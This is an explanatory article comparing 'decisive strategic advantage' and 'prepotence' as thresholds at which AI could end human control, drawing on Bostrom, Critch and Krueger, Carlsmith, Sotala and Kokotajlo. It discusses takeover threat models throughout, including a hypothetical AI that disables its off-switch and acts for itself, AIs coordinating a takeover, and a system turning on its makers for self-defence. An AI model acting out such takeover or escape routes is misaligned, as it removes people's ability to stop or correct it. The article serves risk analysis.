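# Decisive strategic advantage and prepotence as thresholds for AI risk

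## What do the two terms mean?

"Decisive strategic advantage" and "prepotence" are terms for the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes powerful enough to end human control of the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first in 2014, and the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the second in 2020. People correct most of their mistakes with technology after the fact, by recalling the product, changing the law, closing the plant or defeating the army that holds the weapon. Both terms concern the point at which AI would give someone, or something, so much power that no such correction could work. Defining that point requires a standard of comparison, because power is relative. The standard could be the strength of rival states and companies, or the strength of all human beings together.

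### Decisive strategic advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers whether one of several projects racing to build machines much more intelligent than people might get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Such a project would have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which he defines as a "level of technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination".

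The advantages need not be weapons. Bostrom mentions the loyalty of an AI system's own parts, which competitors could not poach or bribe as they might employees. How large an advantage must be depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. According to a later version of the entry, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it may require safety from every existing or future attack. On that reading, a state that could ruin every other country but would be ruined in return has no DSA.

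Bostrom applies the term DSA to projects, while later writers apply it to any actor that can hold or contest power as a unit, such as a state, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. It is not always obvious which actor holds the advantage. Bostrom uses the Manhattan Project to distinguish the people who build a powerful system from the people who decide what happens to it. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, most of them as construction workers or building operators, but the US military controlled them, the government directed the military, and the government answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. Sometimes no single actor holds the advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, points out that the copies of one AI program could together be far more capable than the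 rest of humanity without giving any one actor a DSA, because different parties might control different copies. She adds that new technologies usually end up distributed in this way.

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", but the idea is older. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor might gain such an advantage, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines. The essay also identifies a military precursor in the early Cold War, when some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a usable nuclear force.

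An actor with a DSA could use it to create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took this word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The term is much broader than world government in the ordinary sense. It covers a democratic world republic, a global dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine whose plans nobody could thwart. It also covers a moral code that had spread everywhere because it was in people's interest to follow and enforce it, if the code was detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world.

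These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He worries that a bad one would leave nothing outside it, so no rival state could overtake it, its people would have nowhere to emigrate, and reformers would have no better-run society to copy.

A DSA is a level of power held by one actor, whereas a singleton is a kind of world order, so either can exist without the other. Countries could form a singleton by treaty even if none of them had ever been able to dominate the others, and an actor could hold a DSA and never use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945, when it developed nuclear weapons, and 1949, when the Soviet Union did the same. He writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during those years, or been in a position to get one. It could have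 built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme, and both Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Instead, the United States proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, under which it would have handed its nuclear monopoly to an international agency, and no great power could have vetoed action against a country that broke the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other side could easily outvote him.

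Bostrom has good reason to write "may". A reader commenting on Grace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle the point now. An unused DSA is hard to verify because the only conclusive evidence that an advantage was decisive is a successful attempt to use it.

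Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not use such power. Most people value extra resources less the more they have, so a state will not stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. Many follow rules or act out a role rather than maximise anything, and they know that revolutions seldom deliver what their leaders promised. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another: if sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each member has a motive to leave the existing rules in place. Finally, conquest takes lives and money. Bostrom doubts that these restraints would hold back a superintelligent AI system as much. The value it places on extra resources might never diminish, it might have no internal factions, and a large enough technological lead would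 let it take over with few losses and little expense.

*Superintelligence* distinguishes having a DSA from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes combining the two, arguing that an option an actor would never take can hardly count as an advantage. On this view, a bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity might give a DSA to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. This makes sense for deciding which attacks to guard against, but it has the awkward result that an actor could gain or lose a DSA whenever its leaders changed their minds. Bostrom's narrower usage lets analysts assess an actor's capabilities before considering its intentions.

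### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger (2020) gave prepotence its technical meaning in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might help prevent human extinction caused by AI. The adjective "prepotent" already meant very powerful or predominant in English. Its cognates in several Romance languages mean arrogant or despotic. As Critch and Krueger note, this is more specific than the meaning they intend, because a technology can be prepotent without ruling over anybody.

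Critch and Krueger apply the word "prepotent" to an "AI system or technology", and they define an AI system unusually broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and so may the people who made them. A single program is therefore an AI system, and so is the whole set of trading algorithms that rival firms run on one stock exchange. In one of their scenarios, a group deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning development, which isn't prepotent because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Another group then releases an open-source algorithm, and the deployed system acquires the missing ability from it and becomes prepotent, although no one team developed the result. Critch and Krueger count this as the deployment of a prepotent system, even though the system was already running when it became prepotent.

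An AI system or technology is prepotent, relative to humanity, if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat (currently the Earth) in a way that meets two conditions. The first is that the transformation must be at least as significant as humanity's entire impact on the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This condition concerns effects on the world, so a computer virus that nobody could remove would meet it only if changes on that scale followed.

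The other condition is that humanity could not stop the transformation. Critch and Krueger call a transformation unstoppable if no collective of humans alive at the time could halt or undo it, even if all its members suddenly agreed that it must be stopped or reversed. Assuming unanimity sets aside disagreement, the most familiar reason people fail to stop things. Critch and Krueger remark elsewhere in the report that the internet has no owner and is not easy to shut down by legitimate means. Yet it would go off if everyone who runs a cable, a router or a data centre agreed to switch it off. The definition assumes that people agree, but they still have only the tools and knowledge they really possess, and only as much time as the transformation leaves them.

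The definition also specifies that merely altering the nature of the transformation does not count as stopping it. Suppose automated industry were spreading across the planet, and people could no longer halt it but could still steer new factories away from farmland. That influence might be enough to keep them alive, but the industry would still be prepotent. Without this qualification, almost any remaining influence over events would count as humanity still being in control. The industry would not be prepotent if people could halt construction, even if they could never remove the factories already built.

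Critch and Krueger chose not to base their concept on superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. First, an AI technology could threaten human survival without all of these abilities, and a narrower capability, such as very fast self-replication, might be enough. Second, they wanted a concept that did not depend on whether AI systems have goals, and they observe that Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to presuppose something close to a rational agent. The main example is his instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

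*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog essay on their report, raises the question of whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is a meaningful idea. Under the two definitions, it is. Superintelligence is a property of an intellect, whereas prepotence depends on what would happen after deployment, so a superintelligent machine that its operators could still switch off would not be prepotent. Whether it would stay that way for long is a factual question that the definitions don't settle.

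### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger place prepotent AI in the middle of three nested categories. The widest is transformative AI, a term they take from the funder Open Philanthropy and which corresponds roughly to their condition on size. A transformative technology changes the world enormously, but people might still be able to stop or undo the change. Prepotent AI is transformative AI whose effects people could not stop or undo. The narrowest category is unsurvivable AI, whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot live. Critch and Krueger also call this misaligned prepotent AI, because they use human survival to distinguish aligned from misaligned systems. A transformative technology may become prepotent years after its release, and unsurvivable later still.

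Prepotence does not imply extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes a podcast interview in which Critch imagines a powerful system that looks after a person without letting that person control it. But he and Krueger expect a prepotent system to be unsurvivable unless people put great effort into making it safe. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperature and pressure, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most states that an unstoppable process could push the Earth into would leave at least one of these human needs unmet. This argument is strongest for a system picked more or less at random from all possible systems. Engineers do not pick at random, and Critch and Krueger grant that the danger depends on how much coordinated care goes into the design. They do not claim to know how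 much care would be enough.

Critch and Krueger call an AI system extinctive if it would lead humanity to extinction even though people could have saved themselves at every step. They place such a system between prepotent and unsurvivable AI because the conditions for human life would never have disappeared.

The table sets out the comparison on which each of the two main terms rests.

| | Decisive strategic advantage | Prepotence |
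|---|---|---|
| What has the property | An actor, such as a state, a company or an AI system | An AI system or technology, which may consist of many units that do not cooperate |
| Whose power sets the standard | The other actors in the world | Any collective of humans who exist at the time |
| What that side could do | Not prevent complete world domination | Neither stop nor reverse the transformation, even in unanimous agreement |
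| Scale | The whole world | At least humanity's own impact on the Earth so far |
| Use | The holder may never use it | The effects would follow from deployment |

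## Does crossing one threshold mean crossing the other?

An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) when no technology is prepotent, and the reverse is also possible. Under several conditions, though, one of the two does imply the other. The definitions differ on who the opponents are, how well they cooperate, whether the power must have any effect, and how long it must last.

### Who is on the other side?

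People often treat a DSA as a lead over rivals, especially when writing about the race to build superintelligence. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, the first actor to build it could use a DSA to stop every other AI programme by force.

An actor may get a DSA through a lead over its rivals, but Bostrom's definition requires domination of the world, and most of the world is not in the race. A company might be ten years ahead of every competitor and still have no DSA, because the police could enter its data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes a DSA as enough military advantage to effectively take over the world, and lists whether other countries could retaliate as an open question. A country far behind in AI might still be able to retaliate with nuclear missiles.

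When the candidate for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is an AI system, its opponents include other AI systems. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, defines a DSA as, roughly, the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. This looks close to prepotence because it mentions only humans as losers, but Carlsmith expects other AI systems to do much of the defending. For instance, people under attack from a superintelligent hacker might need a superintelligent system to protect their computers. He says an AI agent has a "unilateral DSA" if it could take over without any other AI agent's cooperation. He proposes preventing this by keeping the rest of the world, including its AI systems, strong enough to resist each agent.

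Critch and Krueger's test for prepotence concerns only what humans could do collectively. Their definition doesn't mention allied AI systems, so applying it to them takes some interpretation. If the defending system is a tool that its owners control, its strength is part of what humans can do, just like the strength of their tanks. If it decides for itself whom to defend, it is only a possible ally, and humans could lose its protection however determined they were. On this reading, a defensive AI system that people do not control could keep an attacker from having a DSA even though the attacker is prepotent.

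### Divided and united opponents

Bostrom's definition leaves open how the opponents respond. Carlsmith describes an AI system that would succeed if it tried, and whether it would succeed depends on how people actually behave, including their feuds and delays. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) adopts a stricter definition, under which the holder has "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". Forming an alliance is a possible move, even for opponents who hate one another, so the holder of a DSA in this strict sense must be able to counter a united response from everyone else.

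Whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are examples of a DSA depends on the reading. A member of Grace's online reading group thought they were, because a few hundred men with superior technology had defeated millions, twice. Others replied that the Spanish had also brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member, answered that an AI system would have such help too. Its takeover, he said, might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI system advising one of them. The Spaniards' ability to recruit local rebels was part of their advantage on the realistic reading, but it counts against them on the strict reading, because a few hundred men could hardly have beaten a united population of millions.

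Forecasting whether a takeover attempt would succeed requires the realistic reading, but an advantage that depends on opponents staying divided may disappear as soon as they understand the danger. The strict reading allows a fairer comparison with prepotence, because the unanimity condition in Critch and Krueger's definition also sets aside disagreement among opponents. However, the two tests assume unity among different groups. A strict DSA must withstand every actor except its holder, including AI systems, while the unanimity condition covers only humans, including the people who deployed the system and profit from it.

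A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that people could lose meaningful control without any AI system or group of systems having a DSA. The commenter counts processes that people won't stop, as well as those they can't, as ways of losing control. Only the processes that people can't stop can be prepotent.

Neither threshold is as sharp as its definition suggests. Carlsmith notes that any takeover attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no point at which an AI system gets a DSA, only a succession of systems, each more likely to win than the last. Humanity's chance of stopping a transformation is also a matter of degree. It might fall from 90 per cent to 10 per cent over several years, with no single event that people would recognise as the loss of control.

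### Having power and using it

An unused DSA need not involve prepotence. Sebastian Hagen, another member of Grace's group, imagined an all-powerful AI system that let human development continue as normal except where it had to block an existential catastrophe. Such a system would have a DSA, and no human could overrule it, but it would not be prepotent if it never transformed the Earth. Whether it would avoid doing so is open to dispute, because permanently ruling out whole kinds of technology could be as big a change as the industrial revolution, and Critch and Krueger's definition includes no measure of size that would settle the matter.

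A finished system on a disconnected computer can already be prepotent, because the definition depends on what would happen if someone deployed it. An AI system that could remake the planet but would not do so after deployment is not prepotent.

A DSA can also lapse. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that a single AI system is bound to dominate. It quotes Bostrom's prediction that the first project to reach superintelligence would have a DSA and "the opportunity to parlay its lead into permanent control" by disabling its competitors. A project that doesn't take this opportunity can lose its advantage. If the United States ever had a DSA, it ended when the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the leader's dominance becomes permanent only because it uses its advantage to shut down the other programmes.

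Human progress cannot end prepotence, because the loss of control that Critch and Krueger describe is permanent. If people found a way to halt the transformation fifty years later, the system would never have been prepotent. Calling a system prepotent therefore means predicting that people will never be able to halt the transformation, which nobody could confirm at the time. Another AI system might still stop a prepotent one, because the definition rules out only humans stopping it.

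### The two conditions as statements about coalitions

Game theorists use an effectivity function E to describe what a group can bring about. The function assigns to each coalition C the sets of outcomes within its power (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasoning About Power in Games*, 2017). If a set X belongs to E(C), the coalition can ensure that the final outcome lies in X, and can therefore rule out every other outcome. Pauly (1999) uses the same idea in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, calling a coalition effective for X if it can guarantee an outcome in X.

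The encyclopedia's example is voting in the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country alone could pass or block such a proposal, so none could rule out any outcome. France, Germany and Italy together could pass whatever the Commission proposed.

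This notation can illustrate both thresholds, although neither Bostrom nor Critch and Krueger write their definitions this way. Let *a* be any actor, and let D be the set of outcomes in which *a* dominates the world. Let S be the set of outcomes in which people have stopped or reversed the transformation that follows the deployment of some AI system.

- **Strict DSA:** D belongs to E({*a*}). Acting alone, *a* can guarantee that it dominates the world, whatever all the other actors do.
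- **Prepotence:** deploying the system would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and S does not belong to E(C) for any coalition C made up of humans.

The words "whatever all the other actors do" cover joint action, so the statement about DSA already allows for a united response. For prepotence, it is enough to check whether all humans acting together could guarantee an end to the transformation. If a smaller group could guarantee this no matter what everyone else did, then all of humanity could too, because it includes that group.

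Written this way, a DSA requires that one actor can guarantee an outcome, while prepotence requires, among other things, that humans cannot guarantee one. Humans' inability to guarantee an outcome does not give another actor the ability to do so. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, neither player can guarantee a win. Similarly, humans might be unable to guarantee an end to a transformation that no actor can direct.

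Only the implication from DSA to prepotence holds. Suppose that an AI system outside human control has a strict DSA and uses it to transform the Earth on the required scale. An actor that could not keep its largest project going against all opposition would not dominate the world, so the AI system can guarantee that the transformation continues. If some coalition of humans could guarantee that it stopped, both sides could carry out their plans at once, and the transformation would have to both continue and stop, which is impossible. So no coalition of humans can guarantee a stop, and the AI system is prepotent.

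Each condition is necessary to the argument. An AI system that never uses its DSA may not transform anything. If its DSA is only of the realistic kind, a united humanity might still beat it. The requirement that the system be outside human control matters most. The proof treats the holder and the human coalition as separate players that can oppose each other. But a government that holds a DSA is part of humanity, so the unanimity condition supposes that it has changed its mind and joined everyone else.

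### Three cases in invented units

Suppose each party has some number of units of power, allies add their units together, and the side with the larger total wins. The table illustrates the differences with invented totals for three cases.

| Case | Power of the candidate | Strongest single opponent | All opponents united | All humans united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One AI against three human blocs | 40 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
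| 2. Two AIs and humanity: the stronger AI | 90 | 80 | 150 | 70 |
| 2. Two AIs and humanity: the weaker AI | 80 | 90 | 160 | 70 |
| 3. A state with an AI it can switch off | 120 | 60 | 60 | 180, including the people who hold the switch |

In case 1, an AI system with 40 units faces human blocs with 30, 25 and 15. It would beat any one bloc but lose to all three together. On the realistic reading it has a DSA if the blocs are certain not to unite, but on the strict reading it has none. It isn't prepotent, because the unanimity condition assumes that the blocs have no disagreements to stop them from uniting.

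That could change without the AI system becoming any stronger. If it destroyed the largest bloc without losses before the others reacted, the two survivors would have 40 units between them and could only match it. Once it destroyed either survivor, humanity could no longer stop it. If the AI system instead persuaded the bloc of 25 to join it, the alliance would have 65 units against 45 and could defeat the rest of humanity. But the AI system would not yet be prepotent, because a sudden agreement among all humans would include the bloc that had changed sides and bring the totals back to 70 against 40.

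Case 2 has AI systems with 90 and 80 units and a humanity with 70. Each AI system is stronger than all humans together, so either would be prepotent if it were transforming the Earth on the necessary scale. Neither has a strict DSA. The stronger one could beat its rival or humanity separately, but together they have 150 units. An alliance with the weaker AI system might save people from the stronger one. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, suggests that humans might form alliances of this kind in a world with several powerful AI systems. But humans could not guarantee that the weaker system would agree. If people controlled the weaker system as a tool, its 80 units would count as theirs, and the system with 90 would no longer be prepotent.

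Carlsmith extends the term DSA to groups of AI systems like these. The two have a coordination DSA if they could coordinate a takeover and it would succeed, as it would here with 170 units against 70. They have a correlation DSA if humans would lose power when both happened to seek it within the same period, without coordinating. The period can be short, or long enough for people to deal with one attempt before the next. He admits that correlation DSA stretches the term, because AI systems that do not coordinate need not be carrying out any coherent strategy. Correlation DSA is also close to prepotence, which doesn't require the systems to cooperate either.

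In case 3, a state has 120 units, most of which come from its AI system, and the rest of the world has 60. The state has a DSA even on the strict reading. But its leaders can switch the AI system off, and the unanimity condition assumes that they agree to do so. The system is therefore not prepotent, even if no one expects the leaders to agree. The state could still use it to conquer others. If the AI system accounts for 100 of the 120 units, disables the switch and begins to act for itself, humanity is left with 80 units, including the state's remaining 20, and can no longer stop it.

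Real power does not add up so simply, and neither did votes in the Council of the European Economic Community. A Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg had one vote and every other country had an even number, so a coalition that fell short without Luxembourg had at most 10 votes, and Luxembourg could only raise it to 11. Luxembourg's vote could therefore never change the outcome of a Commission proposal. Bales identifies a more general difficulty. Showing that one party's gains in power cancel out another's losses requires a common measure of both, and there is no agreed way to convert between an army, a fortune and a talent for persuasion. The switch in case 3 has no number assigned to it, although it can remove most of the state's power in a moment.

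### An attack that destroys the attacker

Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that it may be unwise to consider only AI systems that achieve a DSA. One of his cases is a system that destroys both humanity and itself in an attack. This is not a DSA as Bostrom defined it, because neither the system nor anyone it could dominate survives. But the system is unsurvivable, and Critch and Krueger count every unsurvivable system as prepotent, since no humans would remain to reverse what happened.

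It would be less clear whether the system was prepotent if the attack killed most people but left scattered survivors. It would be prepotent only if the survivors could neither stop nor undo a sufficiently large transformation. The system's own survival would not matter, provided that the effects continued without it.

Sotala uses the term major strategic advantage (MSA) for advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI system can have an MSA without having a DSA or being prepotent. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers a system that launches its plan too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. If the survivors then shut it down, it had an MSA but no DSA, and it wasn't prepotent. Such a system need not aim to take over the world. Sotala suggests that it might turn on its makers merely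 to act more independently and to defend itself against more powerful AI systems.

### "Power over" and "power to"

Philosophers distinguish power over other people from power to do things, and this distinction seems to explain at least part of the contrast between the two thresholds. World domination seems to be power over everyone, while a prepotent technology can transform the planet without anyone having to obey it.

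Bales uses the distinction between power over others and power to do things to examine a gap in arguments about AI takeover. One party has power over another, roughly, if it can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. This doesn't always disempower the other party, as when a basketball coach directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. When the power is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination. Domination always has a victim, so he says it has a "dual nature". Power to do things, the capacity to take a broad range of actions, need not have a victim. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and other people gain better health.

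Bales therefore argues that humans do not necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power relies on power being useful for many different goals, and this concerns power to do things. Humans lose power only if something more is true, for example if the AI systems use their abilities to control people or take resources that people need.

The distinction partly fits the contrast between the thresholds. It explains how the attack in Sotala's case can be prepotent even though it leaves nobody to command. It also shows why very great power may not naturally lead to domination. Bales suggests that an AI system has reason to seek power over humans if it can profit from their labour or has something to fear from them. Both reasons would weaken as the system improved, so domination may be likely only in a "Goldilocks zone" where the system is strong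 enough to control people but still weak enough to have a reason to. A system beyond that zone might take the resources it wanted without controlling anyone. If this transformed the Earth and people could not stop it, the system would still be prepotent.

But prepotence is more than power to do things, because it exists only where humanity lacks the power to stop or reverse what is happening. In this respect it resembles domination, which always has a victim, and differs from the cancer researcher's power, which leaves everyone else's options intact. DSA is also hard to classify, because it is the ability to gain power over everyone rather than that power itself, and its holder might gain that power by building things that no rival could build.

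A third notion, power despite resistance, fits both thresholds better. The sociologist Max Weber, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, defined power as the probability that an actor could carry out his own will "despite resistance". The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, treats power despite others as a category alongside power over them and power to do things. Niko Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, summarises the proposal as defining an agent's social power as its capacity to bring about a certain kind of outcome with the assistance of some agents and despite others. For a DSA, the outcome is world domination, which the holder must be able to achieve despite every actor that has not joined it. For prepotence, the outcome is a transformation of the Earth, which must continue despite all humans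 acting together. However, this definition still assumes an agent that has the power, and Weber's assumes a will, whereas Critch and Krueger deliberately allowed for technologies that are not agents and have no will.

Both thresholds can also miss a large loss of human power. Bales uses the term "disenfranchisement" for humans losing their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and he imagines a future in which this happens almost everywhere except on Earth. Humanity keeps most of the planet and weapons destructive enough to deter an attack, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. No AI system strictly dominates the world, because humans could retaliate. These systems would not have to be prepotent either, because Critch and Krueger's definition concerns changes to humanity's habitat, which is still the Earth.

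## How large a lead over rivals would be decisive?

Writers on AI usually express a lead in time. One project is a year ahead of another if the second will need a year to reach the first's current level. This measure applies to battleships as well as computer programs, so we can draw examples from history. But progress is far faster in some periods than in others, and an estimate that doesn't account for this can be badly wrong.

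### Thirty years in the industrial age

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) used military history to estimate how large a lead would be decisive. He put the chance that one project or AI system would be able to gain a DSA at 30 per cent or more, even accepting for the sake of argument the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He was answering people who often cited Christiano and expected AI to spread as industrial technology had. They thought no single project would get a DSA because many projects would improve gradually, trade with and steal from one another, and combine against any front-runner.

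Kokotajlo began by asking how far ahead a state would have had to be in the past. He used the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another can expect to win about nine times in ten. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that it would also have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 if the whole country had travelled back in time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. His evidence was mostly about weapons. For example, he wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together.

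The next step was to divide the lead by the increase in speed. If a thirty-year lead was enough at the speed of the industrial age, a three-year lead should be enough at ten times that speed, and a lead of 0.3 years, or nearly four months, at a hundred times.

Kokotajlo used a small model to answer the usual objection that, to get that far ahead, one project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. In the model, projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use all the public ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas has the most to work with, even if the others together discover many more.

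Hoarded technology gives a project an advantage only while it stays secret. Kokotajlo argued that if technology advanced ten times faster, leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because they would still depend on people in companies and governments. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law but failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak much less than a national economy. He also did not expect investors, whose demands for profit might force a project to sell its secrets, to become ten times more impatient.

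In Kokotajlo's illustrative scenario, the leading companies stop publishing when the first is a year ahead of the second, and leaks later cut that lead to six months. He equates six months at the new speed with 15 to 150 years in the industrial age, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Six months would match the thirty-year lead only if progress were at least sixty times faster, so the scenario supports his conclusion only in the upper part of Christiano's range.

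### Why speed shrinks a lead

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the world finds 100 useful ideas a year and the leading project has 300 that nobody else knows, so its rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone starts to work ten times faster, the world finds 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of only 0.3 years. The lead required for a DSA also falls, from thirty years to three, but it amounts to 3,000 ideas in both cases. The leader therefore has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the acceleration.

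Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project shares nothing, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period of acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

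The table extends the invented example. In this version, the leader starts with 300 secret ideas, makes either 10 or 30 per cent of each year's discoveries, and keeps all its own discoveries secret. Its rivals publish everything, nothing leaks, nobody rediscovers the leader's ideas, and the pace of discovery stays constant.

| Pace of discovery | Value of 300 secret ideas | Lead needed (3,000 ideas) | Time to build it with 10 per cent of discoveries | Time to build it with 30 per cent |
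|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas a year | 3 years | 30 years | 270 years | 90 years |
| 1,000 ideas a year | 0.3 years | 3 years | 27 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 ideas a year | 11 days | 0.3 years | 2.7 years | 11 months |

Faster progress shortens the time the leader must keep its ideas secret, even though it needs just as many of them, and this saves part of the original argument. A commenter on the review suggested that hoarding ideas would become easier if technology accelerated while leaks and spying did not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He still thought a DSA was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

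Kokotajlo also suggested that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a DSA. In the table, this outcome is plausible if progress is a hundred times the industrial pace, but implausible at ten times. A real leader might do better than the table suggests, because its secret discoveries could speed up its own research, or worse, because its rivals keep secrets too. The analysis also depends on the assumption that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. Kokotajlo acknowledged this and hoped that someone would find historical data to test it.

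Kokotajlo reports, with some surprise, that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. But he doubted that a smaller body, such as a company, could do it. Kokotajlo answered that small bodies often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company capturing the US government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after AI systems had already captured the company.

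The British East India Company is a precedent for a company gaining the power of a state. It began as a chartered trading firm, acquired its own army and the right to collect taxes, and came to rule large parts of India. It did not need to be stronger than Britain, whose government tolerated and often assisted it. If a company can gain a state's power in this way, it may need only a small lead over other companies, and it would face the same obstacles as anyone trying to seize power within a state.

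### The European conquests as a test

Kokotajlo also cites colonial history as evidence that a technological lead can be decisive. Small, advanced nations regularly beat large empires and coalitions. Portugal was a small and fairly poor kingdom in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, yet its ships and cannon let it hold fortified posts along the coasts of Africa, India and Southeast Asia. By 1910, Kokotajlo writes, any one of the great powers could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. One commenter on his review thought Western Europe nearly had a DSA, if one counts its culture as a single unit.

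But Europe was not a single unit. European states dominated distant societies while failing to dominate their neighbours, who had similar ships and guns. This is good evidence that a large lead wins wars, but it doesn't do much to show that anyone can gain such a lead over their closest competitors. Kokotajlo attributes this failure to leaks. European states also formed alliances against several powers that tried to dominate the continent, and competitors in a race to build AI could do the same.

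Kokotajlo replies that countries would find it harder to pool AI research than to run a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could get a DSA. This second reply is consistent with the definition, but it makes a DSA less alarming, because a coalition that includes most of the world has few outsiders left to dominate. Kokotajlo acknowledges the difficulty when he wonders whether the "entire world economy" already counts as a project with a DSA. He thinks the description would fit a coalition AI project better, because only a few people would control it.

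The thirty-year figure has weaker support than the general claim. Nobody has measured how many years ahead the conquerors were, and in many cases the gap was surely much longer than thirty. Members of Grace's reading group pointed out that disease and local allies also contributed much to the conquests in the Americas. The comparisons of ships and aircraft concern battles, while world domination would also require governing the losers. Kokotajlo calls himself "no historian", and his Elo ratings are guesses about wars that could never take place.

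The conquered societies also had no way to attack the conqueror's homeland, whereas several countries today could destroy the capital of a state that was defeating them.

### From a better model to a stronger country

Kokotajlo thought that a gap of about a year between the first and second projects was normal in technology. One can measure the gap between AI developers by how long a rival takes to release a model that does equally well on the same tests. A gap of several months would fall within the range of 0.3 to 3 years that he originally considered decisive, but this would not imply that the leading developer, or its country, was close to a decisive strategic advantage.

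Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments could look at the same test results and disagree about which of them was stronger.

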